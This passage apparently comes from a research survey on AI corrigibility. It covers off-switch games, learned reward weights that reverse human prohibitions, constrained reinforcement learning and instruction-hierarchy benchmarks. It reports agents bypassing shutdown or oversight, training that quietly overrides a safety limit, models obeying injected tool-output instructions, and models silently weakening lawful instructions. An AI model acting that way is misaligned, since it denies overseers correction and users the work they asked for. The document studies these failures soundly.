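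Critics have built a broader objection on this point, called the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no uncertainty left that would give it a reason to defer. The post *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* argues that this shouldn't count heavily against making agents uncertain about their goals. According to a reply to the post, the central disagreement is whether designers can build a learning method that reaches the right answer in the end. They still need one because uncertainty doesn't keep an agent correctable after it has seen all the evidence. Many of the critics doubt that anyone can build such a method, which is why they want agents to accept correction.

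In the long run, the coffee robot obeys only the orders it already agrees with. This is harmless if its model is right, but if the model is wrong, the owner can no longer correct it by giving orders.

### Mistakes that the person can't correct

An agent can be impossible to correct even when the person makes no mistakes and the agent learns from everything the person does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. The robot knows the two shapes but not which one the person wants. Two blocks are stacked, and the person can put the next one on top or at the side. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape allows either move.

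Suppose the robot starts with a 25 per cent belief in the right shape. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot reasons that everyone who wanted the right shape would do this, as would half of those who wanted the wrong one. Its belief in the right shape rises to 40 per cent, which is still less than half, so it builds the wrong one. The person's other move fits only the wrong shape, so it would make the robot surer of that shape. If the robot's belief in the wrong shape starts above two thirds, no move by the person can prevent the mistake.

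They solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would do better to put the block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side clearly signals the right shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of tasks this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, whatever the robot believed at the start. Other researchers worry that such a robot would misread people who don't choose their moves this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot would still respond more to what people do than one that sees their actions only as work on the task.

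Carey's main objection concerns errors that no signal from the person can reveal. In one of his games, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which, and the agent can learn it from their orders. But in one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

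Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects a payoff of at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. The programming error coincides with the dangerous case 5 per cent of the time, causing an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in any game, so they would do better not to use the agent.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that the agent reasons from a correct model. The faulty agent is uncertain, but it never considers that its reward function might contain an error. Carey found that the person could expect to gain 0.9 if the agent couldn't avoid the switch and had to obey the shutdown order regardless of its own estimates.

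Freedman and Gleave take the objection seriously but note that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey answers that an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to do what the person wants, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem.

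### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

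| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has to decide from the version alone. They refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3 but the person would have refused for fear of a crash.

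Garber and colleagues show that an agent can defer less to a person who is better informed. In a variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), if the person sees only the first digit, the best average result is 1, which the agent achieves by always asking. If the person sees the full version number, the best average rises to 4/3, but the agent has to run one of the two types of code without asking. When the agent does ask, the person can infer that the code is of the other type and use the full version number to decide whether to allow it.

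The agent could also tell the person what it knows. In the first example, a person who knew both the version and the type of code would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing any value. But when it can communicate only part of what it has observed, adding one possible message makes it defer less in some games.

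They don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also point out that the values in these games may not capture everything a person cares about, so maximising them isn't always best. In the file example, the person might have accepted a lower average to approve every deletion.

### Agents that keep only a best guess

The agents in these games keep track of how uncertain they are, but many machine learning systems don't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines what difference this makes. Its agent first learns from a set of the person's choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. It can then adopt a new option, keep the existing one or let the person decide.

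If the person sometimes makes mistakes, an agent without uncertainty provably never gains by deferring. It is already sure which option is better, so it expects that asking can only introduce errors. If asking itself also has a downside, such an agent won't defer even to a perfectly rational person.

In 1,000 simulations, agents learned from 30 imperfect choices each, using four estimation methods. The agents sometimes deferred with the three methods that tracked uncertainty, but never with the fourth, which kept only the most likely estimate. The differences among the first three were fairly small. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

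They count every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch, which makes the result sound more alarming than it is. An agent that adopts a recipe without asking may still leave its switch working. But the result applies widely, because the shaping weights in BiPaRS and the scores from an ordinary reward model are also single estimates, and an agent that relied on them alone would have no reason to check with anyone.

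*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, shows that the way developers collect choices can make a rational person look unreliable. An employee deciding on a refund may care about both the cost and the company's returns policy but have no fixed way to trade one against the other. If one option is cheaper and the other fits the policy better, the employee may be unable to rank them. When forced to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

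An agent that expects a single consistent ranking will treat these reversals as errors. If it is also certain of its own estimate, it will stop deferring to someone who has made no mistake. The researchers propose letting people answer that they can't rank two options, and having the agent estimate each person's concerns separately from one another. Developers generally train language models on preference data that don't allow that answer.

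## Telling a human error from an instruction the agent cannot justify

Some human guidance is information about how to reach a goal, such as a passenger's tip that the back road is quicker. Other guidance determines what the goal is or what is off limits, such as a car owner's rule against toll roads. The tip was wrong if the back road turns out to be slower, but the rule isn't wrong just because a toll road would be faster, since the owner probably knows that already.

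In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the passenger has theoretical authority and the owner has practical authority. A theoretical authority's judgement, like a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directive is a reason to do something. Owens, in *What is the Problem with Authority*, takes the command as the standard example of practical authority. Someone who follows a doctor's advice lets the doctor decide but isn't obeying an order.

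A *legitimate instruction* is a direction from someone entitled to set or limit the task, and it binds even when the agent's own estimate disagrees. Joseph Raz argued that such a directive replaces some of a person's other reasons, while other philosophers treat it as a strong reason to be weighed alongside the rest. A learned weight on human guidance fits neither view, because the strength of an order then depends on how much reward disobeying brings.

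### The same arithmetic for a mistake and a prohibition

In the two-action case, A was the better action and the person mistakenly put a bonus of 2 on B. Suppose the person instead puts a penalty of 2 on A, meaning "do not do this". They have a good reason, perhaps that A wakes the neighbours, but the true reward does not account for it.

| Guidance, with weight z | Adjusted reward for A | Adjusted reward for B | A's lead over B |
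|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken bonus of 2 on B | 1 | 2z | 1 − 2z |
| Prohibition: penalty of 2 on A | 1 − 2z | 0 | 1 − 2z |

The expected policy update depends only on how much A's reward exceeds B's, so it is the same in both cases. The true return also still equals the probability of choosing A. BiPaRS therefore changes the weight on the prohibition exactly as it changed the weight on the mistake, until the weight is negative.

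After thirty rounds the weight is −0.64, which turns the penalty of 2 for doing A into a reward of 1.28. The agent now does A 97 per cent of the time, slightly more often than an agent that never received the prohibition. The chance of A falls early in training, so someone who checked only then would think the prohibition was working.

BARFI has the same problem, because its implicit gradient is also the same in both cases.

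A larger penalty can survive whether or not it is legitimate. If the penalty on A is 20, the first update cuts the chance of choosing A to below 1 per cent. The agent then tries A so rarely that the weight settles at about 0.95, and the agent keeps obeying. A mistaken bonus of 20 on B would survive in the same way.

### A torque limit that lowered the score

Hu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on simulated robots, where the agent decides how much torque, or turning force, to apply at each joint. The shaping reward was

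f = w · (0.25 − average torque)

where w brings the reward to the same scale as the true reward. The agent gains when its average torque is below 0.25 and loses when it is above.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) introduced the limit in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* to make the robots' motors last longer. Their method subtracts a torque penalty from the reward and strengthens the penalty whenever average torque exceeds the limit. The table gives their results on the five robots that Hu and colleagues later used.

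| Robot | Torque, no limit | Torque, with limit | Score, no limit | Score, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 24.0% | 94 | 73 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 26.0% | 2,611 | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 24.3% | 617 | 606 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 25.2% | 3,364 | 592 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 26.7% | 2,990 | 1,547 |

All five robots scored lower with the limit. Walker2d is odd because it was just under the limit without any penalty and still lost most of its score. For the others, a lower score may be acceptable if it makes the motors last longer, but the score doesn't measure motor life.

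Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit was originally a safety constraint, but say they care only about the true reward. They trained each method with 10 random seeds, for 4.8 million steps on Walker2d and 3.2 million on each of the other robots. On Hopper, the two meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS scored far higher than every other method, including the one Tessler and colleagues designed to enforce the limit.

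With BiPaRS, torque fell more slowly on Swimmer and HalfCheetah and rose on Hopper and Walker2d. Under the meta-gradient versions, Hopper's torque first fell and then climbed again, much as the two-action agent first avoided A and then returned to it. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithms tried lower torque and abandoned it when it didn't help. Rising torque shows that the guidance was no longer holding torque down, but it doesn't prove that the weights became negative, since the true reward alone can favour forceful movement.

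The researchers wanted to show the drawback of following a shaping reward completely, so by their own standard this was a success, and no real motors were at risk. But they also count rules and constraints among the prior knowledge their method should handle, and they suggest that designers can use the learned weights to judge the quality of their rewards. A designer who did so here would conclude that the torque limit was a poor one, but a low weight shows only that the limit lowers the score.

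### Why more orders may not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't identify mistaken prohibitions from behaviour alone, however long it observes the person.

In this model, a person has a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The agent knows what the person would do in every situation and has to work out which pairs of p and R would produce that behaviour.

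Every possible reward function R can explain the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores R and always produces that behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a correct explanation also gives one that fits. For example, someone who wants to avoid A and is good at getting what they want behaves just like someone who wants A and is equally bad at getting it.

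Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A is harmful and that the person gives the right order 80 per cent of the time. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is beneficial and that the person gives the wrong order 80 per cent of the time. Under both hypotheses, each order against A has a probability of 0.8 and each order in favour of A has a probability of 0.2, so the odds are still nine to one after a thousand orders.

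Advise breaks this tie using the agent's own experience of the reward, and BiPaRS uses the true return. Both therefore rely on the true reward covering whatever the order was about, which it does for the mistaken bonus but not for the prohibition.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think she will probably lose, judging by his confidence. These opposite wishes both lead her to call. An observer who knew how she reached her decision could work out which wish she had, provided they could tell what each step in her thinking meant.

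Without further assumptions, whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could suffer.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A planner that ignores what the person wants but reproduces everything they do seems contrived, so this preference might rule it out.

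Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour wouldn't reliably identify what the person wants. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can be used to compute it, and a few more lines of code turn the result into an absurd explanation, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or wants only to do exactly what they do. These absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest one possible. It also adds very little length to reverse both parts of a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and acts to get as little of it as possible.

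They then argue that a sensible explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, in one experiment an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the explanation would have to account for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments.

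The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that certain basic operations have short programs, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

Critics object that the argument would also apply to physics, where favouring simple explanations seems to work well. One could explain the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The sensible explanation of a person may be very long and still be the shortest one that generates their behaviour.

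This is a good objection to the conjecture, but the reversed explanation is still almost as short as the sensible one. The comparison with physics is also limited. A physicist who only wants predictions can use any explanation that fits, but *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up post, points out that we work out someone's preferences in order to satisfy them. An agent with the reversed explanation would predict the person perfectly and then do the opposite of what they want.

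### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about who has made a mistake.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) measured how much one such assumption matters. They simulated 12 kinds of people, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, moving around a grid. They then trained a neural network to learn how each person planned and what they wanted.

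An agent that acted on what the network inferred people wanted earned 86 per cent of the maximum reward on average when the network started as a model of a rational planner, and 3 per cent when it did not. Yet the version without that starting point predicted people's moves better. For a fully rational person on new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the other version. Accurate prediction therefore did not show that the network had learned what people wanted.

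*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together for language models instructed to follow particular priorities. As evidence for this approach, it reports that estimating both predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone. But the inferred preferences sometimes differed from the instructed ones, and the paper acknowledges that its assumed model of behaviour may be part of the reason.

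Assumptions about noise also affect what counts as an error. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices with the values they put on the same options. Stable preferences can produce fewer patterns of answers if the noise is independent of those preferences. An economist could therefore treat the same pattern as noise under one assumption and as evidence of unstable preferences under another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from several standard models before an agent draws the wrong conclusions about what someone wants.

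A mistaken choice can also carry information. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals their preference. An agent that discarded the optimist's move as an error would lose that information.

In the noisily rational model, a low reliability estimate normally means that the person is careless. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, instead has the robot treat it as a sign that its own model may be inadequate to explain the person's behaviour. When people showed the robot how to stay close to a table but its model didn't include distance from the table, its confidence stayed low however many demonstrations it received. In a study where 12 people physically corrected a robot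 arm, this approach reduced unintended learning.

A robot with low confidence can ask for clarification, learn less from the input or ignore it. Only asking reliably protects a legitimate instruction, because ignoring a prohibition still overrides it. Bobu also warns that a flexible but wrong model may still fit the person's behaviour in some way, leading the robot to mistake a gap in the model for noise.

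An agent that had correctly worked out what a person wants would still need to recognise that person's authority. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can either leave a person alone or take over their behaviour. If the person is at all irrational, taking over gives a higher score, because the agent could at least make them pursue their own wishes perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet represent self-determination.

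### Questions to ask before downweighting guidance

Designers can't tell an error from a legitimate instruction by looking at the weights, so they have to use what they know about the guidance and its source. Most importantly, they need to know whether the true reward measures what the guidance protects. In the cart-pole test with reversed guidance, the guidance was about keeping the pole upright, which the true reward measures, so BiPaRS had good grounds for reversing the guidance. The torque limit, by contrast, protects the motors, which the true reward leaves out.

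A reward can seem to cover an instruction when it only partly overlaps with it. Tessler and colleagues note that the Humanoid robot's reward already includes a penalty for energy use. A designer might assume that this covers the torque limit, but a robot can use an acceptable amount of energy and still strain its motors. Running the agent without the limit can't show whether the limit is justified, because we would expect a higher score both if the limit is bad and if the score omits the limit's purpose. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to find out what the limit is for.

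If the score did include the cost of replacing worn motors, the agent might find that 0.25 was stricter than necessary. The engineer could then treat 0.25 as information about how to protect the motors, while still treating the decision to protect them as an instruction.

A designer should also ask whether the adviser could know something that the agent can't observe. In pole balancing, only the positions and speeds of the cart and pole matter, and the agent can observe them. But an engineer who smells burning near a motor knows something that the joint sensors may not detect. In such cases, the agent's disagreement is only weak evidence that the adviser is wrong.

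Even a small chance that an adviser knows something the agent doesn't can be enough reason to obey. Suppose that breaking a prohibition gains 1 point if the prohibition was a mistake and loses 50 if it wasn't. Breaking it then has a positive expected value only if the chance of a good reason is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. But almost anyone might know something the agent doesn't, so a designer who considered only whether hidden knowledge was possible would never downweight any guidance. It is more useful to ask whether the adviser has a source of information relevant to the instruction. A maintenance engineer has one for instructions about motors, but a toddler in a driverless car has none for instructions about traffic.

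The agent also needs to know whether the person gave advice or set a limit, and whether they were entitled to set that limit. The 50-point bonus for the centre of the grid was part of the task if the designer wanted the agent to read the gauge there, and otherwise it was advice. The agent can't tell which from the number, so the designer has to record it when writing the reward.

A limit can still contain a mistake. If an engineer types 0.025 instead of 0.25, the robot may barely move, and the agent would have strong evidence of a typing error. The agent should report the problem and let the engineer correct the number. If it learned a negative weight instead, the robot would start moving and the engineer might never notice the error.

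Treating all guidance as a limit would also be a mistake, because an agent that had to accept the bonus for the centre as written would circle there forever. When designers can't tell which kind of guidance a person has given, they can compare how easily each error would be noticed. Following bad advice lowers the true reward, so the error shows up in the score. Overriding a limit that protects something outside the true reward, such as the motors, can raise the score, so the error may go unnoticed until they fail.

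## Keeping instructions out of reach of the learned weights

Once a designer marks a piece of guidance as a limit, the training method has to treat it differently from advice. BiPaRS and BARFI can't do this by themselves, so the designer has to add a safeguard, such as a separate penalty for breaking the limit or a minimum value for the learned weight. Developers of language models mostly try to train the model to recognise whose instructions take priority.

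### A penalty that grows when the agent breaks the limit

*Constrained reinforcement learning* looks for the policy with the highest true return among those that respect a limit. The designer defines a cost c, such as the torque at a robot's joints, and a limit d on its average. Tessler and colleagues, who introduced the torque limit that later lost its hold under BiPaRS, enforce it with a penalty whose size depends on a *multiplier* λ:

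adjusted reward = r − λ · c

new λ = λ + η · (average cost − d)

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier λ changes, and λ can't go below zero. With η = 1 and a limit of 25 per cent, an average torque of 31.5 per cent would raise λ by 0.065, and an average of 24 per cent would lower it by 0.01.

The second formula doesn't include the true reward, so the multiplier changes based only on whether the agent stays within the limit. A learned shaping weight, by contrast, falls when following the guidance lowers the true return. The rule is still in use, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it in the same form.

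In the two-action case, a person has prohibited A, the action with the higher true reward. The cost is 1 whenever the agent does A, and the limit is zero. In this example, the penalty on A equals the multiplier, which starts at 2. The multiplier's step size is 0.1, because Tessler and colleagues' method requires the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. In the first round, the penalty lowers the chance of A from 50 to 44 per cent, and the multiplier rises by 0.1 × 0.44 to 2.04. In the second round, the chance of A falls to 38 per cent and the multiplier rises to 2.08.

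The table compares this agent with one that learns a weight on the same penalty, as in BiPaRS.

| Rounds | Penalty on A, learned weight | Chance of A, learned weight | Penalty on A, multiplier | Chance of A, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 34% | 2.16 | 23% |
| 10 | −0.24 | 50% | 2.24 | 11% |
| 20 | −1.22 | 94% | 2.31 | 5% |
| 30 | −1.28 | 97% | 2.34 | 3% |

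A fixed penalty of 2 would also have worked here, but designers seldom know the right size in advance. Tessler and colleagues tried the same fixed penalty on six simulated robots. It cut average torque from 36.7 to 16.6 per cent on one called Ant, barely changed the torque on Humanoid, and reduced the score on HalfCheetah from 2,990 to about zero. A multiplier adjusts the penalty to each robot.

### Where constraints fall short

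The agent can break the limit many times before the multiplier is large enough. If the multiplier in the two-action case starts at zero, the agent at first learns to do A, because nothing discourages it. The chance of A peaks at 83 per cent after 14 rounds and doesn't fall below 50 per cent until round 29. Such violations may be acceptable in a simulator, but not with real motors or real neighbours. If the system can recognise a prohibited action in advance, removing it from the agent's choices is safer.

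Tessler and colleagues prove that their method ends up within the limit, but only under certain conditions. For example, an agent that keeps reducing its torque in small steps must not get stuck above the limit. In their experiments, three of the six robots finished slightly over the limit. The Ant robot finished at 15.2 per cent, far below the limit, and lost about a fifth of its score. Because the limit applied to average torque, a robot could stay within it and still strain a joint with brief bursts of force.

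A constraint also enforces a badly set limit. With the engineer's mistyped torque limit of 0.025, the multiplier would keep rising until the penalty outweighed the reward for walking. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) addresses limits that make a task impossible by treating them as soft and using a meta-gradient to find a compromise between reward and violations. This suits a limit that was only a rough preference, but for a real prohibition it brings back the original problem, because training again determines how much disobedience the reward justifies.

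The engineer could use the multiplier as a warning instead. At the exact solution, it equals the extra true return the agent would gain per unit that the limit is relaxed. If the multiplier is very large, relaxing the limit slightly would raise the true return considerably, so the engineer can check whether they typed the wrong number or the motors really need that much protection.

Constraints and learned weights can work together, with the weight z applying only to advice f:

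adjusted reward = r + z · f − λ · c

But the designer also has to change the score that the upper level uses to set z. Suppose some of the advice favours the prohibited action A. If the upper level counts only the true reward, it will raise z because doing A increases that reward, and the multiplier will have to rise to compensate. Subtracting the penalty from the upper level's score as well removes this conflict, because advice that leads to violations then scores worse.

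### Limiting how far a weight can fall

A simpler safeguard is to restrict learned weights to non-negative values, which prevents the agent from learning to do the opposite of what a person asked. In the two-action case, however, this would barely help enforce the prohibition. Its weight would fall from 1 to 0 in about ten rounds and stay there. After thirty rounds, the agent would do A, the prohibited action, 94 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent without the restriction.

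Banning negative weights also prevents the learner from using the information in advice that is consistently wrong. If its weights could not go below zero, BiPaRS could at best have learned to ignore the reversed guidance in the cart-pole test, instead of benefiting from it.

A floor above zero can preserve a prohibition if it is high enough. With a floor of 0.6, the penalty on A never falls below 1.2, more than the 1 point A earns, so the agent learns to avoid A. With a floor of 0.4, the penalty can fall to 0.8, and the agent learns to do A. The right floor therefore depends on how much the agent can gain by disobeying. If A later became worth 2 points, a floor of 0.6 would no longer be enough, whereas a multiplier would rise to match.

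The same floor of 0.6 would protect the mistaken bonus of 2 on B, so the agent would keep choosing the worse action. No single floor can both correct the mistake and preserve the prohibition. The designer has to set a low floor for advice and a high one for instructions, which again requires deciding before training which guidance is advice and which is an instruction.

### Showing people which advice the agent rejected

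Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that people who advise an agent and then see it succeed tend to assume that the advice helped. Their method, which builds on BiPaRS, lets them check whether it did.

The person first compares pictures of the agent in different situations, two at a time, in a knockout tournament. Suppose there are four postures. Upright beats crouching, leaning beats fallen, and upright beats leaning in the final. The method turns the results into a *preference tree*, with each posture placed above those it beat. Upright is at the top, with crouching and leaning below it and fallen below leaning.

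The method then computes the shaping reward from the tree. Postures that beat nothing receive a fixed negative score. For every other posture, the method takes the score of each posture it beat directly, adds a bonus for how many rounds further the winner got, and averages the results. If the fixed score is −1 and each round is worth 1, crouching and fallen score −1, leaning scores 0 and upright scores 1. The method estimates the reward for postures outside the tree from the most similar ones inside it.

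BiPaRS learns a weight on this reward as usual. To produce the agent's own tree, the method repeats the tournament with the same opening pairs, but the posture with the higher adjusted reward now wins each match. If crouching now beats upright, the person can see that training has overridden that part of the advice. The method can produce this tree at any point in training.

Verma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid whose true reward was for walking. When the advice matched the true reward exactly, the learned weight was nearly constant and the two trees agreed. In the other test, a person preferred the robot to stand upright, which the researchers classed as bad advice because it didn't match the true reward. The robot still scored close to the best possible. Its tree showed that it preferred bent postures, which the score alone would not have revealed.

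The researchers then showed both trees from the second test to 20 people. All of them recognised that the trees expressed different preferences. After reading that the first tree favoured a straight posture, 85 per cent agreed that the second favoured a bent one. This is encouraging, but the test was small and easy. The correct answer to both questions was yes, so people who tended to agree with whatever they read would have done well. The agent's behaviour may also differ from the preferences shown in the trees, which describe the reward it learned from.

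The person who wanted the robot upright may have had a good reason, such as a camera on its head that needs a clear view. They could see from the two trees that training had overridden this wish, and ask the designer to make it a constraint. An agent can use Milli and colleagues' check on the first ten orders to detect that its model may lack a feature. The person can use a preference tree in a similar way, and is more likely to know what the missing feature is. The comparisons take up the person's time, and like the "ask" action in Asmar and Kochenderfer's experiments, they are only worth making if someone acts on the answer.

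### Ranking instructions by who gave them

Language models receive many instructions that nobody can express as a measured cost, such as a shop's rule that its assistant mustn't discuss competitors. Developers therefore train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by their source. In the hierarchy that *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes, the company that makes the model sets baseline rules. Businesses that build products with the model can add rules within those limits, usually in a *system prompt* placed before the conversation, and users rank below them. Text that the model reads while using a tool, such as an email or a web page, has no authority.

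*IH-Challenge* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach this ranking. In each exercise, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the model earns a reward for following the higher-ranked one. The reward doesn't depend on whether following the instruction turned out well, so the model is still rewarded for following a rule that makes it less useful. Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its score from 0.96 to 0.99 on a separate test in which users try to get a tutoring assistant to break its rules. Its score on a test of avoiding unnecessary refusals also rose, from 0.79 to 1.00, which suggests that the model hadn't simply learned to refuse more.

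Unlike a constraint, the ranking has no multiplier that grows after each violation once training is over, so it is important to measure how often models follow it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user tries to get around a rule in the system prompt, for instance by asking for "a couple of examples" when the rule forbids the word "example". In the others, text returned by a tool contains instructions that would change how the model carries out the user's request. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

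| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The best models did very well, but good results on one kind of conflict didn't guarantee good results on the other. Compliance also varied by rule. Models obeyed a ban on one specific tool 89.5 per cent of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2 per cent. This may be because a total ban often makes it harder to help the user, though the test doesn't establish this. Stating the rule more firmly, with a warning to ignore attempts to override it, raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent in a matched set of conflicts between system prompts and users.

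Models do much worse when instructions have more than two or three levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns instructions to many explicit ranks. The best of the 13 models tested got 42.7 per cent of cases right, and GPT-5.4 got 39.4 per cent. OpenAI had reported over 99 per cent for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels. A large organisation has many levels of authority, so the lower figures may be more relevant to models that work inside one.

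Stating the order of priority doesn't solve this. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a sentence telling models that a set of written procedures took absolute precedence over the agent's memory. With Llama-70B, the share of answers that followed the procedures on format questions rose from 32 to 83 per cent, but with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the share on factual questions fell from 52 to 41 per cent. Worryingly, the sentence also turned a refusal into compliance in most runs, although it didn't mention safety or permissions.

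### What developers now write down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* publicly describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

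The revised Model Spec comes closest to the subject of learned trust in its discussion of what people "really" want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model which privately decides what a person really wants would be substituting its own judgement for theirs. The model should point out consequences the person may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. OpenAI applies the same principle to instructions from developers and from itself.

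The robot that makes coffee for an owner who has just ordered tea breaks this rule. Under the Model Spec, it could mention that the owner usually has coffee, but it should make tea if the owner still wants it. This sometimes produces the wrong drink, but it also lets the owner change their mind.

Some protections in the Model Spec are optional because users can override rules set at the user level, though rules at the highest level bind everyone. Mowshowitz regrets that the October revision moved the rule about controlling side effects down to the user level. Under a section added in the same revision, models should support correction and shutdown and state any disagreement openly.

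Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. According to THE Journal's report on the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. A meta-gradient method would weaken the rules instead. At publication, Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models places less weight on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the difference has grown. But the version published in January 2026 also asks Claude to follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even when the business hasn't given one. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly delivering a weaker result.

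None of these documents guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully meet the revised Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. AlShikh's *I Know Better Than You* (2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful and clear business tasks, such as writing up payment terms that two companies had already negotiated, and measured how often each model weakened or altered an instruction without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8 per cent of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7 per cent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon had the highest rate among them, at 13.8 per cent.

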